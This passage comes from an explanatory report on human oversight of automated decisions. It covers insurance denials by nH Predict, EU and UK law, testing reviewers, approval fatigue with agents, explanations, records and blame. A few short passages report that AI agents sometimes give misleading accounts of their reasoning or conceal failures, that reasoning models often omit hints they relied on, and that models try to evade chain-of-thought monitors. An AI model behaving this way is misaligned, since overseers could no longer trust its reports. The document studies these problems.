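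nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how long he will need to stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains who uses the estimate. The company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help set the dates on which they check whether he still needs the facility. A coordinator may approve further care but may not deny it. If she can't tell whether the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. The company says that only these physicians deny care, and that they assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict.

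On this account, a human with full authority makes every denial. The estimate could still affect what happens to a patient, because it influences when his care is reviewed. The physicians' workload also matters, because a physician would have less than 15 minutes for each case if each coordinator referred two a day, and less than three minutes if each referred ten.

Other reports concern the coordinators' incentives. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered says the target was for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the reports are right, a coordinator who thought a patient needed another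 week had a reason not to approve it, and the physician who received the case might not have known about that reason.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need. The spokesperson said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

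The complaint alleges that patients who appealed a refusal of care won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would look again at the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the others may be much lower. Still, if physicians had really examined those 200 cases the first time, appeals would probably not have reversed nine out of ten.

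The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and the nH Predict algorithm in 2019. Because the insurer adopted both at once, the increase does not show what the algorithm contributed.

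No court has yet decided whether physicians or the algorithm made the decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, because the insurer's documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The March 2026 order then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about:

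- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians;
- what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool.

The company can withhold the source code. This probably won't hurt the plaintiffs much, because the dispute is about how people used the estimate, and the pay and performance records should be better evidence of that.

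The plaintiffs also claim that they paid for human review and did not get it. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members would not have paid the same premiums if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised process. In September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The plaintiffs still have to persuade the court to let them represent other members.

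Other insurers face similar lawsuits. One accuses Humana of using nH Predict to deny claims wrongfully, and BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed. Another alleges that Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second, which is too fast for any doctor to review them. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent three million people.

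Some states now require a clinician to make such decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, a medical director must review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Arizona wording is better because it covers how the physician decides as well as who signs. But UnitedHealth says its physicians already work this way, so even with such a rule, settling the dispute would require evidence of what they do. Federal law may also prevent states from applying such rules to Medicare Advantage plans.

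### What the law counts as human involvement

In the EU, some of a person's rights depend on whether a human took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

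Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, organisations cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a loan. It argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. Without the court's rule, an applicant could be left without legal protection, because the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score, and the bureau would not count as having made a decision.

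Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score can be hard. Frequent agreement with the score is not enough, since the Dane County judge's decisions matched 70% of recommendations she had never seen. A better test is how often the lender refuses applicants with a poor score but a good file. If it refuses nearly all of them, the underwriter's involvement makes little difference. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

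The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, such as a credit score. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers should not apply recommendations routinely, but should weigh them against all the available data and other relevant factors. Reviewers should also have the authority and competence to disagree.

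The Act also makes automated decisions easier to use. Unless they use sensitive data such as health records, organisations can generally let software make significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British lender whose underwriters only sign off on the software's decisions may therefore be free to automate them, but it must still give applicants these safeguards, because the signatures don't exempt it.

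Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

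These duties cover power and knowledge fairly well, but self-control and intentions much less. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and does not require a hospital or bank to measure its reviewers' catch rate. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them an override button and 500 cases a day, and claim to comply. A regulator could argue that oversight at that pace is not effective, but would need evidence.

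Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. Police can jail someone because of a mistaken match, so the exemption could remove even this weak check where it matters most.

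The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

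### How to test a reviewer

To show that its human review works, an organisation needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows neither. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The officers may have deferred to the system, or it may usually have been right.

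Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct. Three of the reviewers below have the same override rate of 5%.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden (of 50) | Correct outputs overridden (of 950) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only errors | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Is right in half of her overrides | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Overrides at random | about 2.5 | about 47.5 | 90.5% |
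| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |

An excellent reviewer of an excellent tool would have a low override rate, but so would a reviewer who has stopped reading. Setting a minimum rate would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

The most direct way to test whether review is real is to plant errors. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS suggests the same for people who oversee automated decisions. A hospital could occasionally replace the haemorrhage tool's output with a wrong one, record what the radiologist does, and reveal the error before her report goes out. It should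 also check how she treats correct outputs, since someone who overrides everything would catch every planted error.

Testing a reviewer with only a few planted errors gives an imprecise estimate of how many errors she catches. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If she catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. A radiologist who checks 50 outputs a day from a tool that is right 99% of the time would need 400 working days to encounter 200 natural errors, and the hospital would still have to find out which outputs were wrong.

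Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who expect them may pay more attention than usual. The extra attention is welcome, but an organisation that stopped planting errors could not assume that its catch rate would stay the same. A court could hardly give a judge a false risk score for a real defendant. It could test her on past cases, but she would know that nobody's liberty depended on her answer.

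Organisations can also audit real decisions. A lender could take a random sample of cases in which its reviewers overrode the AI or accepted its recommendation, and have an independent underwriter judge them without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. The sample needs to include accepted recommendations because any errors the reviewers missed will be among them. The audit comes too late for most of the people affected, and it works only if the underwriter can recognise an error. Where outcomes become known, as with defaults on approved loans, the lender can compare them with the underwriter's judgments.

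The time spent on each case is easy to record, but it exposes nominal review more easily than it proves real review. A reviewer who took ten seconds to approve a file that takes four minutes to read did not read it, but one who had it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. An average can also hide the problem, since one difficult case that takes an hour can make up for dozens that nobody read.

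This helps the public only if someone outside the organisation sees the results. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to disclose whether their human oversight is genuine or symbolic, and publish the results when they test it.

### When AI acts faster than people can check

AI agents make review harder because they multiply the number of actions to check. Suppose a lender's agent takes 40 actions on each application, such as opening bank statements, extracting an income figure and asking for missing documents. An underwriter with 50 applications a day would have 2,000 actions to check, which leaves about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

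If she checks only the final recommendation, she has 9.6 minutes per application again. But an early mistake may by then be hard to see, because a misread bank statement has become an ordinary-looking income figure. If each action is right 99.5% of the time and mistakes are independent, about 18% of applications will contain at least one mistake.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents are badly designed for oversight. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Reading the full record would take too long, and the record may be inaccurate because agents sometimes give misleading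 accounts of their reasoning or conceal failures.

The paper's main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who let a system do the work lose the skills they need to check it. That claim fits the fall in unassisted adenoma detection in Poland. However, the paper is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and it does not measure how many bad actions reviewers let through.

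Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and interfaces that help users understand what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. These measures could help a reviewer pay attention but would not give her time to check 2,000 actions.

The lender would have to choose which actions need approval. It might let the agent read documents freely but require approval before the agent refuses an applicant or sends money. If two actions per application needed approval, the underwriter would review 100 a day, with 4.8 minutes for each. The other 1,900 actions would go ahead without her review, so the lender would have to rely on testing and random checks to find errors in them.

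Careless approvals could also affect later versions of an agent. Developers commonly train the models behind these agents on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this training could reinforce the effects of poor oversight. If an underwriter approves a bad action because she is tired, and the developer treats her approval as a sign of quality, the agent may become more likely to repeat it.

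## Explanations, records and appeals: what current AI systems provide and lack

An underwriter with enough time to read a file may still not know why the software gave it a bad score, and the applicant usually knows even less. An explanation can help the underwriter notice a mistake before deciding, or help the applicant understand afterwards what counted against him. A record lets an investigator reconstruct the decision, and an appeal can change it. Institutions often provide one of these without the others.

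### How reasons come out of a model

Explaining how a model works in general is different from explaining why it produced a particular output. A bank's validators need to know which factors the model uses, what data its developers trained it on and how accurate it is. An applicant who is refused a loan mainly wants to know which facts about them lowered their score.

Even a simple model's decision can have more than one correct explanation. Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 100, so an applicant who gets 85 is refused.

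| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Share of credit limit used | 20 | 32 | 34 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 17 | 28 |
| Recent credit applications | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 85 | 101 | 130 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on the share of his credit limit he uses (12), followed by payment history (5). Compared with all applicants, he lost the most on payment history (20), followed by credit use (14). Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule that governs refusal notices, lenders may use either comparison. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore truthfully give him different main reasons.

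He may care more about what would have changed the result. If the scorecard gives 35 points to people who use less than 30% of their credit limit, he could reach exactly 100 by paying down his cards. He can't undo his late payments, so a notice that mentions only those leaves him nothing to do but wait. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how researchers have come to require that such advice include steps people can take, not just the smallest change that would alter the score.

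Many machine-learning models have no fixed points for each factor, because the effect of one depends on the others. A model might put the risk of default at 4% for an ordinary applicant, 6% for one with heavy debts, 5% for one with a short credit history and 12% for one with both. If the debts are added first, the short history accounts for 6 of the 8 extra percentage points. If the short history is added first, it accounts for only 1. A popular method uses Shapley values, from game theory, to average over the possible orders, and attributes 3.5 points to the short history and 4.5 to the debts. This is a sensible convention, but another could produce different reasons from the same model.

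### Whether explanations help reviewers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Developers often hope that explanations will help reviewers notice when the AI's reasons are bad. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) suggested that people ignore explanations that are too much work to check. In its maze-solving experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify.

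Recent results are mixed too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. After the explanation, they were right 48.8% of the time but were more confident. The effect was much the same whether the AI was right or wrong. The explanation may have come too late to change many minds, because people had already reacted to the AI's answer. Still, a radiologist who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate has less reason to seek a second opinion.

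*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a small benefit from explanations, which raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable fall in how often they overrode wrong advice. This is an improvement under the joint-accuracy formula, because reviewers wrongly override fewer correct outputs and catch about as many errors. But the gain came from more agreement with good advice, and the paper cautions that this does not show that people could tell good advice from bad.

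The form of an explanation seems to affect how persuasive it is. According to the earlier research that *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reviews, a wrong highlight on an image can persuade people more than a wrong sentence, and the two together can mislead them even more. When the highlight and the text conflict, people are more likely to question the AI. Similarly, in the lending experiment, evaluators were best at catching the algorithm's errors when its recommendation conflicted with the reasons it gave. A mark on a head scan shows the radiologist where to look, but a paragraph explaining why the region must be a bleed may only make her more willing to believe it, especially if she has nothing else to check it against.

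### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can write plausible reasons for an answer that it reached in another way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

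Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. Written reasoning may also reveal more on harder problems. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models have more difficulty hiding what they are doing when they cannot complete the task without writing out the steps.

A doctor can still make good use of a model's stated reasons by treating them as an argument and checking each one against the patient's notes. An investigator who wants to know what caused the output needs other evidence. If a model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's low income, the investigator could change only the applicant's postcode, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes.

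### Refusal notices in the United States

US lenders must give refused applicants a statement of reasons. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require the reasons to be specific, include the principal ones, and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group, reports that these requirements apply even if an applicant might not understand how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

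The CFPB explained in two circulars how these duties apply to AI. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), addressed lenders that use complex algorithms. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that lenders could not use such an algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. According to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, this applied even if they bought the model from another company.

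The bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could not tick the nearest item on Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons if it did not describe the real reason. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to add details such as the type of shop or what she bought.

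Neither circular is still in force, because the bureau withdrew both in May 2025. They were among the 67 guidance documents counted in SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau objected to its past use of guidance in general and did not single out either circular as wrong. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but also announced that it would cut its enforcement to what the law requires.

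The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The 2026 rule that removed disparate-impact liability does not seem to have changed this, since Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) does not list refusal notices among the three main changes. But a lender that gives vague reasons now has less to fear from the federal bureau, and applicants can rarely tell whether the reasons on their notices are the real ones.

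### The right to an explanation in the EU

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the person could not be expected to follow either. For a credit profile, the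 court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The court reasoned that people cannot effectively use their right to contest an automated decision without knowing the reasons for it. The right to an explanation can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what that explanation had to contain.

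This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the SCHUFA ruling, these include credit scores on which a lender relies heavily. If an underwriter makes the decision herself, the applicant may lose the right to this explanation, even though the software influenced her.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They then have the right to have the organisation explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human was involved in making it.

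Credit scoring and many police and court uses fall under Article 86, but the haemorrhage tool probably does not. The article covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, whereas most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device. National or EU laws can also restrict the right to an explanation, which may matter most in policing. It is unclear how far anyone can use the right before the Act's postponed high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, because Article 86 relies on the same high-risk classification.

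### Reasons a doctor can check

The FDA does not regulate software that advises health professionals as a medical device if it meets four conditions set by US law. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this rule. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one from 6 January.

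The guidance recommends telling professionals:

- what the software is for, and for which patients;
- what information it needs, and how good that information must be;
- how the developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results;
- which facts about this patient are missing or unexpected.

Most of this is general information about the software, and only the last item is specific to one patient. A doctor who knows that the developers tested a tool on few people over 80 can be more careful with an 85-year-old, but she may still not know why the tool estimated his risk at 30%.

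Software for critical, time-sensitive tasks does not meet the condition, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not. The FDA regulates the haemorrhage tool however well it explains its output, because the tool analyses medical images and so fails a separate condition.

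Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which discusses the version of 6 January, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern about automation bias. The objection to the citation is fair, but the trials of radiologists and physicians described earlier support the concern better.

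A more serious weakness is that the condition concerns what the software allows doctors to do, not what they actually do. A developer can supply all the recommended information and avoid FDA regulation even if a hospital that buys the software gives its doctors only two minutes per patient. The software would then be used without prior testing by the FDA, and the hospital's doctors would not have time to check its advice.

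### What a record needs to contain

Explanations help people during or soon after a decision, but an investigator may examine it months later, when the model has changed and the reviewer has forgotten the case.

| Record | What it would let an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether an update caused the error |
| Input | Whether the model used wrong or missing facts |
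| Output, including warnings | What the software recommended |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Whether she could have noticed the error, and whether she saw the AI's output before forming a view |
| Her decision and reasons | Whether she changed the output, and why |

Without the input and the model version, nobody can rerun the model to check whether it should have produced a different output. Researchers could study the faulty risk scores in Allegheny County only because they could compare the scores screeners saw with the correct ones.

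Records can easily omit what the reviewer saw, because a system can save its output without saving what was on the screen. Suppose a tool reports a 55% probability of haemorrhage and warns that the image is blurred, but the hospital's viewer displays only "no urgent finding". Anyone who relied on the tool's log would think the radiologist had been careless, although she never saw the warning.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most systems, the article does not list what each entry must contain, so a developer could record that the model ran and produced a score without recording what an underwriter saw or why she agreed with the score.

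The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Logs for these systems must include when someone used the system, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Such a log would have shown the software search in the Kentucky case, but not why the detective accepted the match.

Developers and the organisations that use their systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months, though other laws can require longer. Six months is short for medicine, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and for lending, where a default may take more than a year. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean they keep them long enough.

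Outsiders often get much less than this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Almost half omitted the study design, more than half omitted the number of training cases, and about 95% omitted demographic information. A hospital could ask the vendor for the missing facts, but a patient would have trouble even learning which version of a device read his scan. In the nH Predict lawsuit, obtaining documents about how staff used the tool took a court order.

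Full records take up a reviewer's time and hold sensitive information about patients and defendants. The reasons she writes down may also be a tidy account she composed after deciding. A sensible compromise might be to automatically save the AI's version, input and output, along with what the reviewer saw on screen, and to ask her for a one- or two-sentence explanation when she overrides the AI or approves a decision with serious consequences.

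### From a notice to a reversal

Suppose the refused applicant's notice lists missed payments as the reason, but they belong to someone with a similar name. He has to understand the notice, get his credit report and dispute the entry with the credit bureau, which then investigates and corrects it. US law gives him no general right to make the lender reconsider, so he may have to apply again. In the EU, a borrower whose refusal was fully automated can usually contest it with the lender directly.

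Mistakes of this kind are not rare. In a study of 1,001 consumers that the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, about one in five got an error corrected on at least one credit report, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to make loans more expensive. The study is old, but it shows that an explanation can help applicants when it identifies a fact they can check. They have much less chance of challenging a decision successfully if every fact is right but the model gives one of them too much weight.

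Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal. People are slow to give up a wrong first answer, as experiments by Berger and colleagues showed, and reversing the decision may also require the original reviewer to admit a mistake to her employer. US rules for Medicare Advantage plans require someone who was not involved in a denial to reconsider it. If that person also refuses, the insurer must send the case to an independent reviewer.

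An appeal merely repeats the first review if the new reviewer starts from the same score and the same wrong facts. The reviewer needs the applicant's evidence, authority to change the result, and preferably a chance to form a view before seeing the AI's output.

### How often people appeal and win

Medicare Advantage plans often require approval before they pay for care. In 2023 they refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 96 were fully or partly reversed, and about 883 were never reviewed again because nobody appealed.

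The figures are quite different for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023 and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered. Both sets of figures include denials made with and without AI, so they don't measure how accurate the software is.

As with nH Predict, a high reversal rate may mean that the original decisions were careless, that people tend to appeal strong cases, or that doctors send in documents that were missing the first time. Whatever the reason, appeals often help the people who make them. To help those who don't appeal, the institution would have to look for patterns in the reversals. If a lender reverses 30 refusals because its software misread the same kind of payslip, it should search for other applicants who submitted that kind of payslip and reopen their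 cases, whether or not they complained.

People with a good case can lose an appeal because of time limits. A Medicare Advantage plan must give at least two days' notice before it stops paying for a stay in a nursing facility, and the patient must normally request a fast review by noon on the day before payment ends. A frail 90-year-old may need a relative to make the request. Defendants have a similar problem if a court reverses a detention decision only after they have lost their jobs.

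### Secrecy and gaming

One of the two main reasons companies give for not disclosing more is that competitors could copy their models. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU rejected such a blanket rule. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case.

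This seems a better solution than letting the company decide for itself. A court can have an expert check whether the explanation matches the model, which CK could not have done even with the formula. In her case, the Austrian court's expert also wanted to see the scores of other people assessed in the six months before and after her, to check that the company had applied the same rule to everyone. But somebody has to bring the case, and few people would do so over a €10 phone contract.

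The other reason for secrecy is to prevent gaming, in which people improve their score without changing what it is meant to measure. The applicant with 85 points could borrow from his brother, pay down his cards for a week and then run up the debt again. This would bring his score to 100 without making him a safer borrower. If many people did this, the lender would have to raise its standards or stop using the factor, and honest applicants would suffer.

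The harm from gaming a score depends on the factor. A borrower who pays off his debts for good has followed the explanation and also become a better risk, which suits the lender. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, since a thief who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it. It is weak for pretrial scores, because a defendant cannot change his age or past convictions before the hearing, and the factors and weights of the Public Safety Assessment are already public. The kind of secrecy the court accepted in *Loomis* mainly protects the developer's business, and it makes it harder for the defendant to show that his score is wrong.

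## Who answers when a supervised AI causes harm

Detroit police arrested a Black man because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Three technology companies had produced the system, and representatives of all three blamed its users. The police chief said on television that the software had not failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

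| Party | What it knew or could have found out | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Researchers had reported that such software was less accurate on Black faces | Tested and improved the software, or withdrawn it |
| Vendor | The customer was a police force in the large US city with the highest share of Black residents | Refused the sale, or set conditions on use |
| Police leadership | Most matches were wrong, nearly all searches concerned Black suspects, and many residents objected | Rejected the system, or banned arrests without other evidence |
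| Detective | The two faces did not match, and no other evidence pointed to the man | Investigated further before the arrest |

The detective had the last chance to prevent the arrest and could have done so with ordinary police work, so some of the blame was fair. But the police chief said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose it returns one match for each of 100 searches. A detective who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and kept all the right ones would still be left with about ten innocent people and four correct suspects. Detectives could not plausibly be careful enough to make that a good system, and only the police leadership and the companies could have changed it.

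Green concludes that they bear more of the responsibility and that cities should ban police face recognition. Readers can agree with him about who was to blame without supporting a ban.

### Too little blame, or blame for the wrong person

Philosophers commonly hold that someone is morally responsible for a harm only if she helped to cause it and understood enough about what she was doing. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets both conditions. An engineer who writes a fixed program can in principle work out what it will do. If the program changes its behaviour by learning from data, neither the engineer nor the operator can fully predict it, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for something they could not foresee or control.

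The gap seems narrower than that for the tools that hospitals, lenders and courts use. Nobody can predict which scans a haemorrhage tool will misread, but a hospital can find out roughly how many. In the earlier example, 16 patients in 1,000 still had a missed bleed after the radiologist's review. A hospital that knows this and installs the tool has accepted those misses. That may be a good decision if its radiologists would have missed more without the tool, but either way someone at the hospital made it and can be asked to defend it. A gap remains when the tool fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

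The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which someone takes the blame but deserves only part of it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the institutions behind it. The captain of the USS John S. McCain was in roughly this position. The two problems can also occur together, because when nobody clearly deserves the blame, it is convenient to blame the person who signed the report.

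Organisations could avoid both problems by accepting responsibility in advance. For example, a hospital could promise to compensate every patient harmed by a misread scan, whether or not anyone was careless. This would close most of Matthias's gap, since an organisation can agree to answer for errors it cannot foresee. It also fits Bovens's definition of accountability, which does not require the actor to have predicted the error.

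A promise of compensation would do less for the radiologist. The hospital could pay the patient and still discipline the radiologist. A vendor could guarantee its tool on the condition that a clinician checks every output, which would make her responsible for the tool's errors again. To protect her, the hospital would also have to specify which errors she will not be held responsible for, such as those in scans she had no time to read. The promise would also do little for patients who never learn that software was involved, or for anyone if the organisation that made it goes bankrupt.

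### When software narrows the choice

How responsible reviewers feel depends on how much choice the software leaves them. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched an autonomous delivery drone get into ten critical situations and had up to seven seconds to respond to each. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI system had disabled none, two, four or five of them as unsafe, depending on the participant's group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash.

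People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, even though the first group felt less responsible. The results for the AI itself were less clear. Overall, participants held the AI and its developers about equally responsible, although on most philosophical accounts software cannot be a moral agent.

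The restrictions improved decisions only when they left people a single action, and so nothing to decide. A company might add a second, useless option so that its overseers feel responsible again, but this would be a pseudo-choice of the kind Sterz and colleagues reject. The study measured participants' sense of responsibility rather than their actual responsibility. The participants were also online volunteers watching simulated flights, and a nurse or judge dealing with a real person might feel responsible whatever the software allowed.

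### What mock jurors think

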